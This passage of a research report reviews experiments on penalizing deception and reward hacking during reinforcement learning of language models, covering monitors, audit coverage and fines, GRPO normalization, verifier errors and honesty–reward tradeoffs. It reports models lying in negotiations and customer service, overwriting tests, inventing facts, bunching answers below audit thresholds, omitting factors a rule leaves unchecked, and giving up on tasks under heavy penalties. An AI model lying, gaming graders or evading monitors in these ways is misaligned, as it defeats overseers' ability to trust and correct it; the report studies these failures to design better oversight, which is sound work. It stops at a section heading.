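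The fixed and updated critique monitors use the same verifier and the same form of accusation, so comparing them isolates the effect of the updates. In SearchQA, updating the monitor eliminated use of the restricted lookup in all three models. In the role-play, it reduced deception to between 6% and 9%. But updates weren't always necessary. In WebShop, Qwen3-8B almost never used the restricted tools even with the fixed monitor, and it completed 80.5% of its purchases without them, compared with 85.9% with the updated one.

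The agents trained with updated monitors also remained useful. They answered 38% to 47% of SearchQA questions correctly without the restricted lookup and completed 67% to 86% of WebShop purchases without the restricted tools. Task success matters here because an agent can also avoid the restricted tools by failing at the task. When Li and colleagues trained the Gemma model to monitor its own reasoning instead, it stopped using the lookup but answered almost no questions correctly.

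The monitor doesn't have to be as capable as the agent. Qwen3-8B deceived in 5.6% of role-play answers and almost never used restricted tools in the other tasks when its monitor was the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. The smaller monitor caught less deception during training and usually needed more updates, but the final results were similar.

The monitor's training data probably matters more. Hollinsworth and colleagues also retrained their probe after reinforcement learning, using the trained model's activations but the same kind of prepared examples as before. The new probe missed about as many of the model's lies as the old one. Li and colleagues train their monitor on the agent's latest outputs, so it can adapt to new kinds of deception as they appear.

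The verifier never learns, however, so it can become the new weak point. If it rejects a correct accusation, the agent isn't penalized for the lie. The full verifier checks that the passages the monitor quotes appear in the record, then reasons about whether they support the accusation. Without the quote check, it approved 51% of invalid accusations, and without the reasoning, it rejected 87% of valid ones. In both cases, the agent used the restricted lookup more than 99% of the time.

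With the full verifier, the measured value of ε was between 0.18 and 0.49, below the theorem's limit of 0.5, and the agent used the lookup in less than 0.5% of cases, which fits the theory. However, the measured values match twice the larger of the verifier's two average error rates, while the theorem's limit applies to the worst error on any record. A verifier can therefore stay below the limit on average and still reject every accusation against one kind of lie, and the agent would then gain from that lie at any penalty weight.

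## Are frequent small penalties better than rare large ones?

Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones when Wang and colleagues compared such schemes directly. The expected-penalty condition doesn't favor either, because it depends only on the average penalty for a lie. That average is 1 point whether 2% of outputs are checked with a penalty of 50 or 20% are checked with a penalty of 5. The calculations below are original unless a source is named.

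### A test with the expected fine held constant

Wang and colleagues trained a model built on Qwen3-1.7B to write answers that a reward model of the same size scores highly. A reward model this small makes mistakes that training can exploit. The researchers used the average score of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as a trusted standard. An answer's unearned reward is the small model's score minus the trusted score, in standard deviations.

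An unchecked answer earned the small model's score. A checked answer earned the trusted score, minus a fine for each unit of unearned reward above a tolerance. Coverage times the fine was 1 in all three main schemes. After 600 training steps, two other language models judged how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

| Answers checked | Fine per unit | Win rate | Share of reward gain that was unearned |
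|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.666 | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 11% |
| 5%, no fine | 0 | 0.680 | 37% |

The win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in frequency, with a 95% interval of 0.016 to 0.065. Most of the rise came between 2% and 5%, so there is little evidence about the benefit of checking more than 5%.

The rare, severe fines halved the unearned share of the reward gain, about as much as the fines at 5% coverage. But the win rate hardly moved, so the model gave up unearned reward without writing much better answers. For a developer who cares only about stopping the fined behavior, 2% and 5% coverage might therefore differ less than their win rates do. But the unearned share is a less neutral measure than the judges' verdicts, because the trusted score was part of the training reward.

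More frequent checks also give more answers the trusted score during training, which could improve the answers even without a fine. The last row of the table shows a test of this at 5% coverage. Checks without a fine raised the win rate by 0.014, and adding the fine raised it by another 0.029, about two thirds of the total improvement. Wang and colleagues did not run this control at 20% coverage, where four times as many answers received the trusted score.

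Replacing the score also makes the schemes less equal than they look. Let c be the coverage and λ the fine per unit. Above the tolerance, one more unit of unearned reward changes an answer's average training reward by

(1 − c) − λc

With λc = 1, this equals −c, a loss of 0.02 at 2% coverage and 0.20 at 20%. The rare fines left the model almost exactly at break-even, so frequent checks may have worked better partly because their total penalty was larger. The control without a fine can't show whether this is so, because an extra unit there still earned 0.95, far from break-even.

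### From answer quality to lying

The audit runs measured answer quality, not how often the model lied. Wang and colleagues tested for fabrication only in models trained without audits. They asked 300 questions about studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist. The Qwen model invented details in 83% of its answers before reinforcement learning and in 97% afterwards. With a reward model built on Llama instead, the figure fell to 17%, but the model also left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10%. It had learned to deflect questions, typically by explaining how to look up the answer.

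Fabrication is similar to deception as defined here, but the invented details don't have to contradict anything in the context. The audits might discourage it. In the starting models, the small Qwen reward model scored fabricated answers 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest admissions of uncertainty, while on the trusted score they were 0.80 to 1.12 below. Fabricated answers therefore had much more unearned reward, which the audits penalized. But nobody measured fabrication in the audited models, so applying the audit results to deception is still an inference.

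### Why rare fines make training noisy

Rare large fines vary more than frequent small ones with the same average. A 2% chance of losing 50 has a standard deviation of 7, compared with 2 for a 20% chance of losing 5. Wang and colleagues trained with RLOO, an on-policy method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. Unlike GRPO, RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the fines entered the advantages at full size. The lowest advantage was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 with 20% audit coverage and −28.7 with 2% coverage.

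Each training step used 512 answers, eight per prompt. The tolerance was set so that a tenth of the starting model's answers exceeded it, so at first about one answer per step was penalized at 2% coverage and about ten at 20%. A single answer with an advantage of −28.7 can dominate an update. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the other seven average 4.1, even if those answers have just as much unearned reward but were not checked. These errors average out over enough steps, but a training run has a limited number. Wang and colleagues attribute part of their result to this noise, though they did not vary it separately.

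Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, provide separate evidence that noise reduces task performance. They trained models on coding tasks where an answer could pass a weak test by cheating, and they could run a reliable test on only some of the passing answers. In one task, Countdown-Code, the model writes code to solve a number puzzle. One method checked random groups of answers and scaled up the corrections so that the average update matched that of checking every passing answer. It nearly eliminated cheating, but the trained models solved 8.0 to 11.5 percentage points fewer new problems than models trained with targeted checks on the same budget. Checking every passing answer came within about two points of the targeted method, so the loss came from the randomness of the updates rather than their average direction. A version that chose the groups less evenly, to reduce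 the noise, recovered most of the loss in a single run.

### Group normalization limits the effect of a large fine

GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which removes the extreme values but also most of the effect of severity. Suppose seven answers in a group of eight earn r and the eighth earns r − λ because of a fine. The group's average is r − λ/8, so the fined answer is 7λ/8 below it and the others are λ/8 above it. The standard deviation is √7 × λ/8, which gives the fined answer an advantage of

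−(7λ/8) / (√7 × λ/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

The fine cancels out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a fine of 5 and a fine of 5,000 produce the same update. This calculation uses the standard deviation as defined in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026). Li, Wang and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which gives an advantage of −2.47, and prove that no answer in a group of eight can have a lower one. The size of the fine still matters in GRPO without the division, which Bay and Yearick show is equivalent to RLOO up to a constant factor.

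With the division, doubling the fine no longer makes up for halving the coverage. In the earlier example of one undetected lie in a group with seven equally rewarded honest answers, the lie's advantage was +2.65. If the detector flags the lie and the fine exceeds the gain, the advantage is −2.65, however large the fine is. Training therefore discourages this lie on average only if the detector flags it more than half the time, so no fine is large enough at 2% coverage.

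The minimum detection rate is lower when lies are common. In a group of four equally rewarded lies and four honest answers, the detector has to flag about 25% of lies, even if the penalty is unlimited. One heavily penalized lie also reduces the advantage of each undetected lie in the group from +1 to +0.38.

Two of Li, Wang and colleagues' runs on Countdown-Code show the effect of normalization. Both checked a random 28% of passing answers and set the penalty high enough to match, on average, the penalty from checking every passing answer. In the last ten training steps, cheating had fallen to 0.82% of answers without normalization but was still at 19.06% with it.

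Their experiments trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems, using normalization and targeted checks, and varied both the frequency and severity of the penalties. About a quarter of the model's answers involved cheating at the start.

| Passing answers checked | Fine | Runs | Cheating in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 3.75 | 1 | below 2% |
| 33% | 6 | 3 | 0% to 0.16% |
| 20% | 6 | 2 | 0.12% and 0.27% |
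| 10% | 6 | 2 | 40.2% and 45.0% |
| 10% | 15 | 1 | 7.9% |

At 10% coverage, the fine of 15 held cheating down for about 15 steps, but cheating then rose again and reached 44.9% when the researchers continued the run. A fine of 6 at 20% coverage worked, even though the expected fine (coverage times the fine) was smaller, at 1.2 compared with 1.5.

A developer who can't run more checks can instead increase the correction after normalization. When Li, Wang and colleagues multiplied the change in the advantages by 3.1 at 10% coverage, cheating fell to 0.04% in the one run they tried. Normalization also affects how several penalties combine, which matters for constrained training.

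These results fit a theorem in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026). Moya and colleagues analyze a correction based on checking only some of the answers that a flawed grader accepts. At the model's current policy, the correction makes wrongly accepted answers less likely if it outweighs the flawed reward's pressure toward them. They also prove that a developer can't tell from the training record alone which accepted answers are wrong, so examining the existing rewards more closely can't replace the checks.

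Some penalty beyond canceling the gain is still necessary. In one LeetCode run, a detected cheat earned the same reward as an ordinary failed answer. Cheating remained at 46.37%, compared with 0.04% under the same targeting rule with a penalty of 6. If every passing answer in a group is a detected cheat and the rest have failed, canceling the gain makes all the rewards equal. Every advantage is then zero, and the group provides no learning signal.

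### When a heavier fine leads to fewer checks

If a trained model does the checking, the size of the fine can also affect how often it checks. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply Becker's model of crime to a solver that may misbehave and an auditor that pays a cost for each check. At the game's equilibrium,

share of answers checked = gain from misbehaving / reward lost when caught

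With a gain of 0.4 from misbehavior, the auditor checks 40% of answers if the penalty for being caught is 1 point and 20% if it is 2. The rate of misbehavior is the same either way, because at equilibrium it depends only on the auditor's own rewards. If a larger penalty made misbehavior rarer than that, checking would lower the auditor's expected reward, so the auditor would check less and misbehavior would rise again. Training may never settle at this equilibrium, which Agarwal and colleagues note is generally unstable. They therefore adjust both models' rewards during training. A developer who raises the penalty while using a trained auditor should track how often the auditor checks afterward.

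### Random and targeted checks

Wang and colleagues also tried checking only suspicious answers, meaning those that their small reward model scored much higher than a reward model from a different family did. With a penalty of 20, this produced a win rate of 0.731, compared with 0.709 for random checks of 5% of answers. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.010 to 0.053, so the difference could be due to chance. The targeted rule was also set to check 5% of answers, but it ended up checking 8.2% as the model changed. Per thousand checks, the gain in win rate was about the same, at 0.0026 for targeted checks and 0.0028 for random ones.

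A model can learn to evade a fixed rule for choosing which answers to check. Taxpayers often report incomes just below a threshold where their tax treatment changes, and economists detect this by looking for an unusual number of reported incomes there. Wang and colleagues applied the same test to the suspicion scores. Just below the threshold for a check, they found 3.7% more answers than a smooth curve predicts, compared with 0.1% more under random checks. This is weak evidence of evasion, because the interval for the difference, −0.2% to 7.6%, includes zero. The share of answers above the threshold also grew during training, so the model did not avoid the checks on a large scale.

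Targeting made a much larger difference in the experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues. With a 33% budget and a fine of 6 on LeetCode, checking random answers left cheating at 46% to 56% at the end of training, about the same as with no checks. Checking random groups did little better. Targeting nearly eliminated cheating in all three runs. It also used about half as many checks, because the budget was a share of the passing answers and fewer answers passed as cheating disappeared.

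Their rule first checks the prompts with the fewest passing answers, whether or not those answers look suspicious, because training reinforces an undetected cheat most strongly there. With normalization, a cheat that is the only passing answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.75, compared with 0.97 if eight answers pass, so each check on a hard prompt removes more reinforcement. Without normalization, the difference is smaller, but the targeted checks still nearly eliminated cheating on Countdown-Code. The two audit studies measured different outcomes and defined their targets differently, so neither shows that targeting in general is better or worse than random checking.

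### Checks that depend on what the model reports

Another natural rule is to check what the model presents as important. At the used-car dealership, this would mean checking the defects that the seller mentions. The seller would then risk a false alarm for each defect they disclosed, but leaving out the gearbox would not trigger a check.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyze this incentive in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. In their setup, a model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. To check a rating, a verifier changes the rated part three times and measures how often the answer changes. The penalty is the squared difference between the rating and that frequency.

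Suppose changing one fact alters the answer half the time. An honest rating of 0.5 receives an average penalty of 0.083 when the verifier checks it, because three trials give only a rough estimate. A rating of 0 would receive an average penalty of 0.333 if checked. But if the chance of a check is proportional to the rating, the verifier never checks a zero, so the omission carries no penalty.

In a simulation, an agent that maximized its expected score under this rule rated 36.9% of the influential factors at zero. When checks did not depend on the ratings, it reported every factor honestly. Reserving 10% of the budget for such checks restored honest reporting for about 98% of factors without increasing the total number of checks. A bonus for each factor that the agent reported and the verifier checked led the agent to exaggerate factors that had no influence.

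Zhang and colleagues also gave five commercial language models a choice of reports. When the prompt listed the expected reward of each report, the models overwhelmingly chose to leave everything out under the proportional rule and to report honestly when checks ignored the ratings. They followed the incentive much less reliably when the prompt only described the rule. The researchers did not train these models on the rewards, but reinforcement learning could produce omissions even in a model that can't work out the incentive, because it reinforces whichever reports happen to score well.

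## How much task performance does an honesty penalty cost?

Much of the reward a model loses to an honesty penalty can be reward it earned only by being dishonest. When Wong and colleagues used a monitor to stop a model from inventing facts in short biographies, its training reward fell by about 0.75. Roughly 0.65 of that had come from padding with unsupported claims, and the other 0.10 was a real loss. That split and the other calculations below are this report's own unless a source is named.

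### Reward the model should lose and ability it should keep

At the used-car dealership, a seller that always lies sells the car 70% of the time, and the best honest answer sells it 30% of the time. Suppose training with a penalty produces an honest seller that makes a sale only 25% of the time. Of the 45-percentage-point drop in sales, 40 points are forgone reward, which only lies could earn, and the other 5 are lost ability. False alarms may have discouraged good honest answers, the seller may have become too cautious, or the penalties may have made training noisier.

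To separate the two costs, a developer needs an honest benchmark, such as a model trained on the same task with the opportunity to gain by lying removed:

total drop = (reward without penalty − honest benchmark) + (honest benchmark − reward with penalty)

The first bracket is forgone reward and the second is lost ability. Without the benchmark, a fall in reward is weak evidence that the model became less useful. Apparent reward can fall while genuine success rises, as happened when Li and colleagues updated their monitor during training.

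### How much of a negotiator's profit comes from lying?

Miceli-Barone and colleagues applied no honesty penalty, so their bargaining experiments show how strongly profit pushes a model toward dishonesty, but not how much task performance a penalty would take away. A buyer and a seller negotiate over an item such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer has a maximum acceptable price and the seller a minimum. In each round, both send a message and an offer, and they trade at the midpoint of the two offers if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. An agent's profit is its share of the gap between the two limits, or zero if there is no deal.

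Another model, GPT-5.2, received both limits and rated how honestly each agent described its own. A score of 0 means an outright lie, 1 means a misleading claim that is technically true, 2 means withholding information without misleading, and 4 means helping the other side even when that hurts the agent.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and with CISPO, a related on-policy method. In the runs below, they trained one side against an untrained opponent. The trained side knew both sides' limits, while the opponent knew only its own. Training normally replaced each profit with its rank among 16 attempts at the same negotiation, but the runs in the last two rows used the profit itself.

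| Trained agent | Change in its profit | Change in its honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Seller, GRPO | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.18 | −0.72 |
| Buyer, GRPO | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Buyer, GRPO, without ranks | +0.32 | −0.30 |
| Buyer, CISPO, without ranks | +0.33 | −0.18 |

Profit rose and honesty fell in every row, but the lies didn't necessarily cause the increase in profit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues observe that their self-trained agents kept sending bland messages while making more aggressive offers. An honest agent could make many of the same offers.

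Two comparisons suggest that much of the profit might remain under an honesty penalty. The CISPO seller was less honest than the GRPO seller but gained less profit, because it lost more deals. Its deal rate fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for GRPO. For the CISPO buyer, removing the ranks halved the loss of honesty but reduced the gain in profit by only about an eighth. Both comparisons use a few selected models, so they are suggestive at best. A training run with an honesty penalty would test this directly.

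Training penalized KL divergence from the initial model, but at β = 0.001 this penalty was too weak to preserve honesty.

The researchers also trained a single model to play both roles against itself. When neither side knew the other's limit, the trained seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO. The two sides also earned less in total because they reached agreement less often. Every deal divides the same total, so joint profit falls only when negotiations fail. The paper's main text reports a loss of up to 0.14 of the available total when both sides are trained, but its appendix gives 0.14 for the trained model selling to an untrained buyer and 0.08 for two trained agents. On either figure, the pair became less honest and earned less, so honesty and joint performance were not in conflict here.

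### Honesty training under commercial pressure

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests customer-service agents whose employer prefers not to give customers what they are owed. In one case, a customer is entitled to a refund on their card, but the agent's private instructions say that cash refunds count against its performance record. The instructions never mention lying. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question to show whether it knows what the customer is owed. If it answers correctly, any false claim it then makes to the customer counts as a lie, including claims about things the question doesn't test, such as fees and deadlines.

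The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to favor conversations that ended with the customer getting what they were owed. They tried DPO, GRPO and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate selected conversations.

| Training | Lying rate | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% (interval 44% to 58%) | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40% | −11 (−18 to −3) |
| DPO | 45% | −5 (−14 to +2) |
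| GRPO | 49% | −2 (−10 to +6) |

Only supervised fine-tuning had a clear effect. The DPO interval still includes reductions of up to 14 points. The GRPO result is weak evidence about the method because training lasted only 50 steps and compared four answers per prompt. Wong and colleagues' standard coding runs lasted 400 steps and used 16.

Selecting conversations by honesty worked less well than selecting them by outcome. Fine-tuning on conversations in which a judge had found no lie changed the lying rate from 47% to 45% (interval for the change: −11 to +6 points). One possible reason is that the outcome test filtered out more bad examples. Only 49% of the sampled conversations ended with the customer getting what they were owed, while 70% passed the honesty test.

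The study provides little evidence about lost ability. The trained models still answered 67% to 73% of the neutral questions correctly, so training hadn't erased their knowledge of the rules, but the study didn't measure how helpful they were. The forgone reward was probably small. The judge found a lie in 30% of the sampled conversations, but only 10% ended with the outcome the company preferred, so most of the lies seem to have gained the company nothing.

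### Three tasks with an honest benchmark

Wong and colleagues come closest to measuring both costs, because they also trained models on versions of their tasks without the loophole. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on three tasks, using ten random seeds for each setting. The model's misbehavior is only a stand-in for lying:

- In the coding task, the model can overwrite the tests. This fools the grader, but not necessarily a person reading the code.
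- In the medical task, a patient suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The model earns 1 point for matching a physician's answer and 0.5 for wrongly agreeing with the patient. The physician's answer isn't in the prompt, so the model's agreement could be an honest mistake.
- In the biography task, the reward counts factual claims, whether or not they are true. The loophole doubles the weight on this count, and the model learns to invent dates, places and awards. This misleads readers, but nothing in the prompt contradicts the inventions.

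The biography task most resembles lying, and its results include separate scores for detail, correctness and writing quality. Detail is the number of claims divided by 15, capped at 1. Correctness is the share of claims that the subject's Wikipedia page supports. The last row adds the scores, counting detail twice as in training, but leaves out a small readability penalty.

| | Before training | Trained without loophole | Loophole, no monitor | Loophole, improved judge | Loophole, improved probe |
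|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Sum, detail doubled | 1.30 | 1.77 | 2.42 | 1.67 | 2.24 |

The judge is a separate language model that scores each biography for signs of gaming the reward. With the improved judge, the sum falls from 2.42 to 1.67. The model trained without the loophole scores 1.77, so 0.65 of the drop is reward gained through the loophole and 0.10 is real loss. The real loss could be larger, because the model trained without the loophole had less incentive to write detailed biographies. An honest model trained with the doubled weight might have included more true facts.

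The lost detail was worth little, because the number of supported claims stayed about the same. Multiplying the average scores gives about two supported claims per biography in both cases, out of at least 14 from the unmonitored model and about six with the improved judge. The checker used only the beginning of each Wikipedia page, so some of the unsupported claims may have been true.

A developer relying on a single performance score could easily misread this result. Wong and colleagues measure performance on this task by adding the three scores with equal weights and subtracting the readability penalty. By that measure, the improved judge reduced performance from 1.46 to 1.25, even though the biographies became more accurate and better written.

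The improved judge nearly eliminated what the researchers count as hallucination, reducing it by 86.2 percentage points. The improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. The probe caught 68% of bad biographies in its test data but only about 30% of those that appeared during training.

In the medical task, performance is agreement with physicians on questions where the patient makes no suggestion. The improved judge cut wrongful agreement by 23.2 points without lowering performance, and the improved probe cut it by 22.4 points but lowered performance by 1.2. Both brought wrongful agreement down to the level of the model trained without the loophole. But the improved versions also used easier training questions, so these results can't be attributed to the monitors alone.

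Wong and colleagues conclude that, across all three tasks, no method fully removed the misbehavior without affecting performance. Earlier accounts were more optimistic. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, which covers the coding and medical tasks, reports performance comparable to training without the loophole. In an earlier abstract, Wong and colleagues say their improvements reduced misbehavior from 70–100% to 0%, but in the full paper, which is the better guide, they claim a return to pre-training levels for only some of the methods.

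### Monitor accuracy, penalties and discarded answers

In the coding task, Wong and colleagues compared a perfect monitor with simulated ones that made random errors and were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. The more accurate the monitor, the more problems the model could solve after training.

For real monitors, accuracy before training poorly predicted the loss in task performance. Before training, two language-model judges, Qwen3-235B and GLM 5.1, each caught about 67% of cheating solutions and flagged about 4% of non-cheating ones. Yet the models trained with them solved 12.7% and 19.4% of test problems, respectively. The model trained with Qwen3-235B did only slightly better than before training and far worse than the one trained without the loophole. Wong and colleagues found that more capable judges lost less accuracy during training, although they tested only four.

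A developer can also discard flagged answers instead of penalizing them, which keeps them out of the reward comparison. Wrongly discarding an answer wastes a training example but doesn't train the model to avoid that answer. This may explain why the improved medical probe did so little damage. It caught 75% of wrongful agreement but also flagged 48% of the other answers, and the researchers discarded everything it flagged. Penalizing nearly half of the acceptable answers would probably have done more damage.

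Discarding flagged answers also does less to discourage cheating. Even with a perfect monitor, cheating took over in four of ten coding runs. The monitor flagged an answer only if it overwrote the tests and failed the real ones. Answers that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the training data and earned full reward, so the model still learned to overwrite tests.

When the monitors were probes, discarding kept the model from learning to change its internal activations to avoid detection, though some cheating still went undetected. Discarding had no advantage over a penalty when the monitors were judges.

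### When giving up earns more than trying

A penalty heavy enough to stop cheating can also make an honest attempt less rewarding than giving up. In the coding task, giving up means writing code that compiles but solves nothing. At a solve rate of 20%, before penalties, an honest attempt earns 2.4 less than cheating and only 0.6 more than giving up.

If the monitor never flags a program that does nothing, an honest attempt earns more than cheating only when the penalty weight exceeds 2.4 / (q − f), where q is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. It earns more than giving up only when the weight is below 0.6 / f. The table applies these limits to the rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training.

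| Monitor | Detection rate (q) | False-positive rate (f) | Honesty beats cheating above | Giving up beats honesty above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 20 | 75 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Probe, sensitive threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-235B judge | 67% | 3.5% | 3.8 | 17 |

With the standard probe, an honest attempt is the best option only within a very narrow range of penalty weights. With the sensitive probe, it is never the best option. Cheating earns the most reward up to a weight of about 3.4, and giving up earns the most beyond that. The judge catches fewer cheats than the sensitive probe, but honest attempts are best over a much wider range of weights because it rarely penalizes them.

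More generally, a suitable weight exists only if

f / q < A / (A + G)

where A is the extra task reward of an honest answer over giving up. In the coding task, the right-hand side equals the solve rate. The sensitive probe has a ratio of 0.45, which is too high when the model solves 20% of problems but low enough when it solves 49%. This is another reason to train on easier problems, which Wong and colleagues recommend on the basis of their experiments. The calculation assumes that detection rates stay constant, so a model that learns to evade the monitor would narrow the range further.

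Wong and colleagues tested penalty weights of 1.5, 3 and 6, which are half, one and two times the reward for a correct solution. Light penalties did not reduce cheating. The calculation predicts this, since every monitor in the table requires a weight above 3. Fewer runs ended in cheating or collapse as the penalty grew relative to the rest of the reward (correlation −0.65).

The heaviest setting could also ruin the model's task performance. In one version, the penalty was proportional to the probe's score, so almost every answer lost some reward. At a weight of 6, the average penalty early in training was close to the 3 points for a correct solution. An honest attempt then received about −1.9, while a trivial program that the probe did not flag received close to 0.5. In 40% of these runs, the model stopped trying to solve the problems. One typical answer was a function that returned its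 input unchanged.

Such collapses were rare, affecting 12 of the project's 670 training runs, and two of those 12 used a different reward design. A developer can't judge an honesty penalty by the absence of lies alone, because a model that has stopped attempting the task also tells no lies.

### What the experiments measured

The table below separates experiments that trace a curve from those that only compare a few separate outcomes.

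| Study | What varied | What was measured | Result | Curve or separate points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Training for profit, with no honesty penalty | Honesty score and profit | GRPO seller: honesty −0.44, profit +0.31 | Two points per agent |
| *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* | Training toward the honest outcome | Lying rate and knowledge of the rules | Supervised fine-tuning: lying 51% to 40%, knowledge roughly stable | Two points per method |
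| Wong and colleagues, coding | Accuracy of simulated monitors | Cheating and problems solved | More accurate monitors preserved more ability | Rough curve with four points |
| Same study, coding | Penalty weight | Cheating, evasion and collapse | Heavier penalties reduced cheating, but some runs collapsed | Three points |
| Same study, medical | Basic and improved monitors | Wrongful agreement and match with physicians | Improved probe: −22.4 and −1.2 points | Separate points |
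| Same study, biographies | Basic and improved monitors | Hallucination and three quality scores | Improved judge: hallucination −86.2 points, correctness 0.11 to 0.32 | Separate points |

Few of the experiments described so far vary the penalty weight. Wong and colleagues tried three weights, and Li, Wang and colleagues compared two fines at each of two coverage levels in their coding experiments. Two or three weights are too few to show whether performance declines gradually or drops suddenly. The lie-detector experiments trace a detailed curve, but they vary the detection rate and don't measure how useful the answers are.

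A developer can't look up how much a given penalty weight will reduce task performance. To measure it, they have to compare training runs with the penalty to runs in which lying earns nothing extra. Each setup needs several seeds, because a single run may happen to cheat or collapse.

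## Can a fixed penalty weight reach every compromise between reward and honesty?

A developer can train a model at every penalty weight from zero upward and still miss some compromises between reward and honesty. The missed compromises depend on what the model can achieve and whether it can choose at random between ways of behaving. Calculations below without a named source are original and assume that a perfect detector checks every output, so each lie incurs a penalty of exactly λ.

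### Why a weighted sum skips some policies

Plot each policy as a point, with its deception rate on the horizontal axis and its average task reward on the vertical axis. Linear scalarization gives each point a training reward of

task reward − λ × deception rate

All points with the same training reward lie on a straight line with slope λ. Maximizing the training reward means sliding this line upward, without tilting it, until it touches the set of achievable points for the last time. Training selects the policy at that point. A larger λ makes the line steeper, which moves the point of contact toward honesty.

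If the upper edge of the set has a dent, a line moving outward never touches a point inside the dent last, because at any slope it still has other points to cross on one side of the dent. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses the term "convex hull" for the policies that some set of linear weights can select.

Suppose a model can follow one of three policies. The honest policy never deceives, the lying policy always does, and the hedging policy gives vague answers, 40% of which mislead the reader.

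| Policy | Task reward | Deception rate | Training reward at λ = 0.3 | At λ = 0.5 | At λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hedging | 0.65 | 40% | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Lying | 1.00 | 100% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Hedging scores higher than honesty only when λ is below 0.375, and higher than lying only when λ is above about 0.583. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the best policy switches from lying to honesty at λ = 0.5 and is never hedging. Hedging is still on the Pareto frontier, because it earns more reward than honesty and involves less deception than lying.

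Hedging earns a reward of 0.65 at 40% deception. This is 0.05 below the straight line between the honest and lying points, which passes through 0.70 at that deception rate, so no λ selects hedging. If hedging earned 0.75, any λ between about 0.42 and 0.625 would select it.

### Random mixtures fill the dent

The dent disappears if the model can randomize between policies. Suppose it follows the honest policy 60% of the time and the lying policy 40% of the time. It then earns 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.70 at a deception rate of 40%, which is more reward than hedging earns, with no more deception. Other probabilities give the other points on the straight line between the honest and lying policies.

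When a model gives one answer to one prompt, choosing at random between any two policies can produce every weighted average of their results, because reward and deception rate are both averages over answers. In longer interactions, a randomizing policy makes a new choice at every step, so the result is less obvious. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the set of achievable outcomes is still convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its points, although researchers had believed otherwise for more than a decade. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, showed that linear weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if policies can randomize, but may miss some if they can't.

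Despite these proofs, some researchers still give dents as a reason to abandon fixed weights. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, argue that no fixed weights can find the best tradeoffs because a language model's average rewards depend too irregularly on its parameters. That irregularity can make training get stuck, but it doesn't create a dent in the set of outcomes if the network can represent the mixtures.

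### Why mixtures don't settle the matter

The 40% mixture and the hedging policy have the same deception rate, but the mixture tells an outright lie 40% of the time. Readers can ask a follow-up question when an answer is vague, but a confident lie gives them no reason to. A developer might therefore prefer hedging even though it earns 0.05 less reward.

The training reward does not reflect this difference because it counts both kinds of deception equally. Suppose the developer instead counts an outright lie as 1 and a misleading vague answer as 0.5. Hedging then has a deception score of 0.2, and a mixture of honesty and lying with the same score earns only 0.60. Any λ between about 0.44 and 0.75 selects hedging. If no fixed weight reaches the compromise a developer wants, the developer may want to check whether the penalty measures the right thing.

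Training may also fail to find a mixture. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) proves that for any linear weights, some policy that never randomizes is optimal, so a mixture can at best tie with it. Lu, Herman and Yu add that most reinforcement learning algorithms favor policies that don't randomize. To represent the mixture, the network must also be able to choose at random between honesty and lying and then stick to that choice for the rest of the answer.

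Even if training produces the intended mix of honest answers and lies, the mix can disappear if the developer sets the model to always give its most probable answer instead of sampling. With one honest answer and one lie to choose from, a model that lies with 40% probability when sampling would become completely honest, and a model that lies with 60% probability would always lie.

Even a developer who is happy with a mixture faces another problem. Here the break-even weight is λ = 0.5, where every lying rate earns the same training reward. Lu, Herman and Yu point out that a tiny error in such a weight leads to one of the extremes, while the exact weight lets the algorithm return an arbitrary mixture.

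### How a KL penalty selects one mixture

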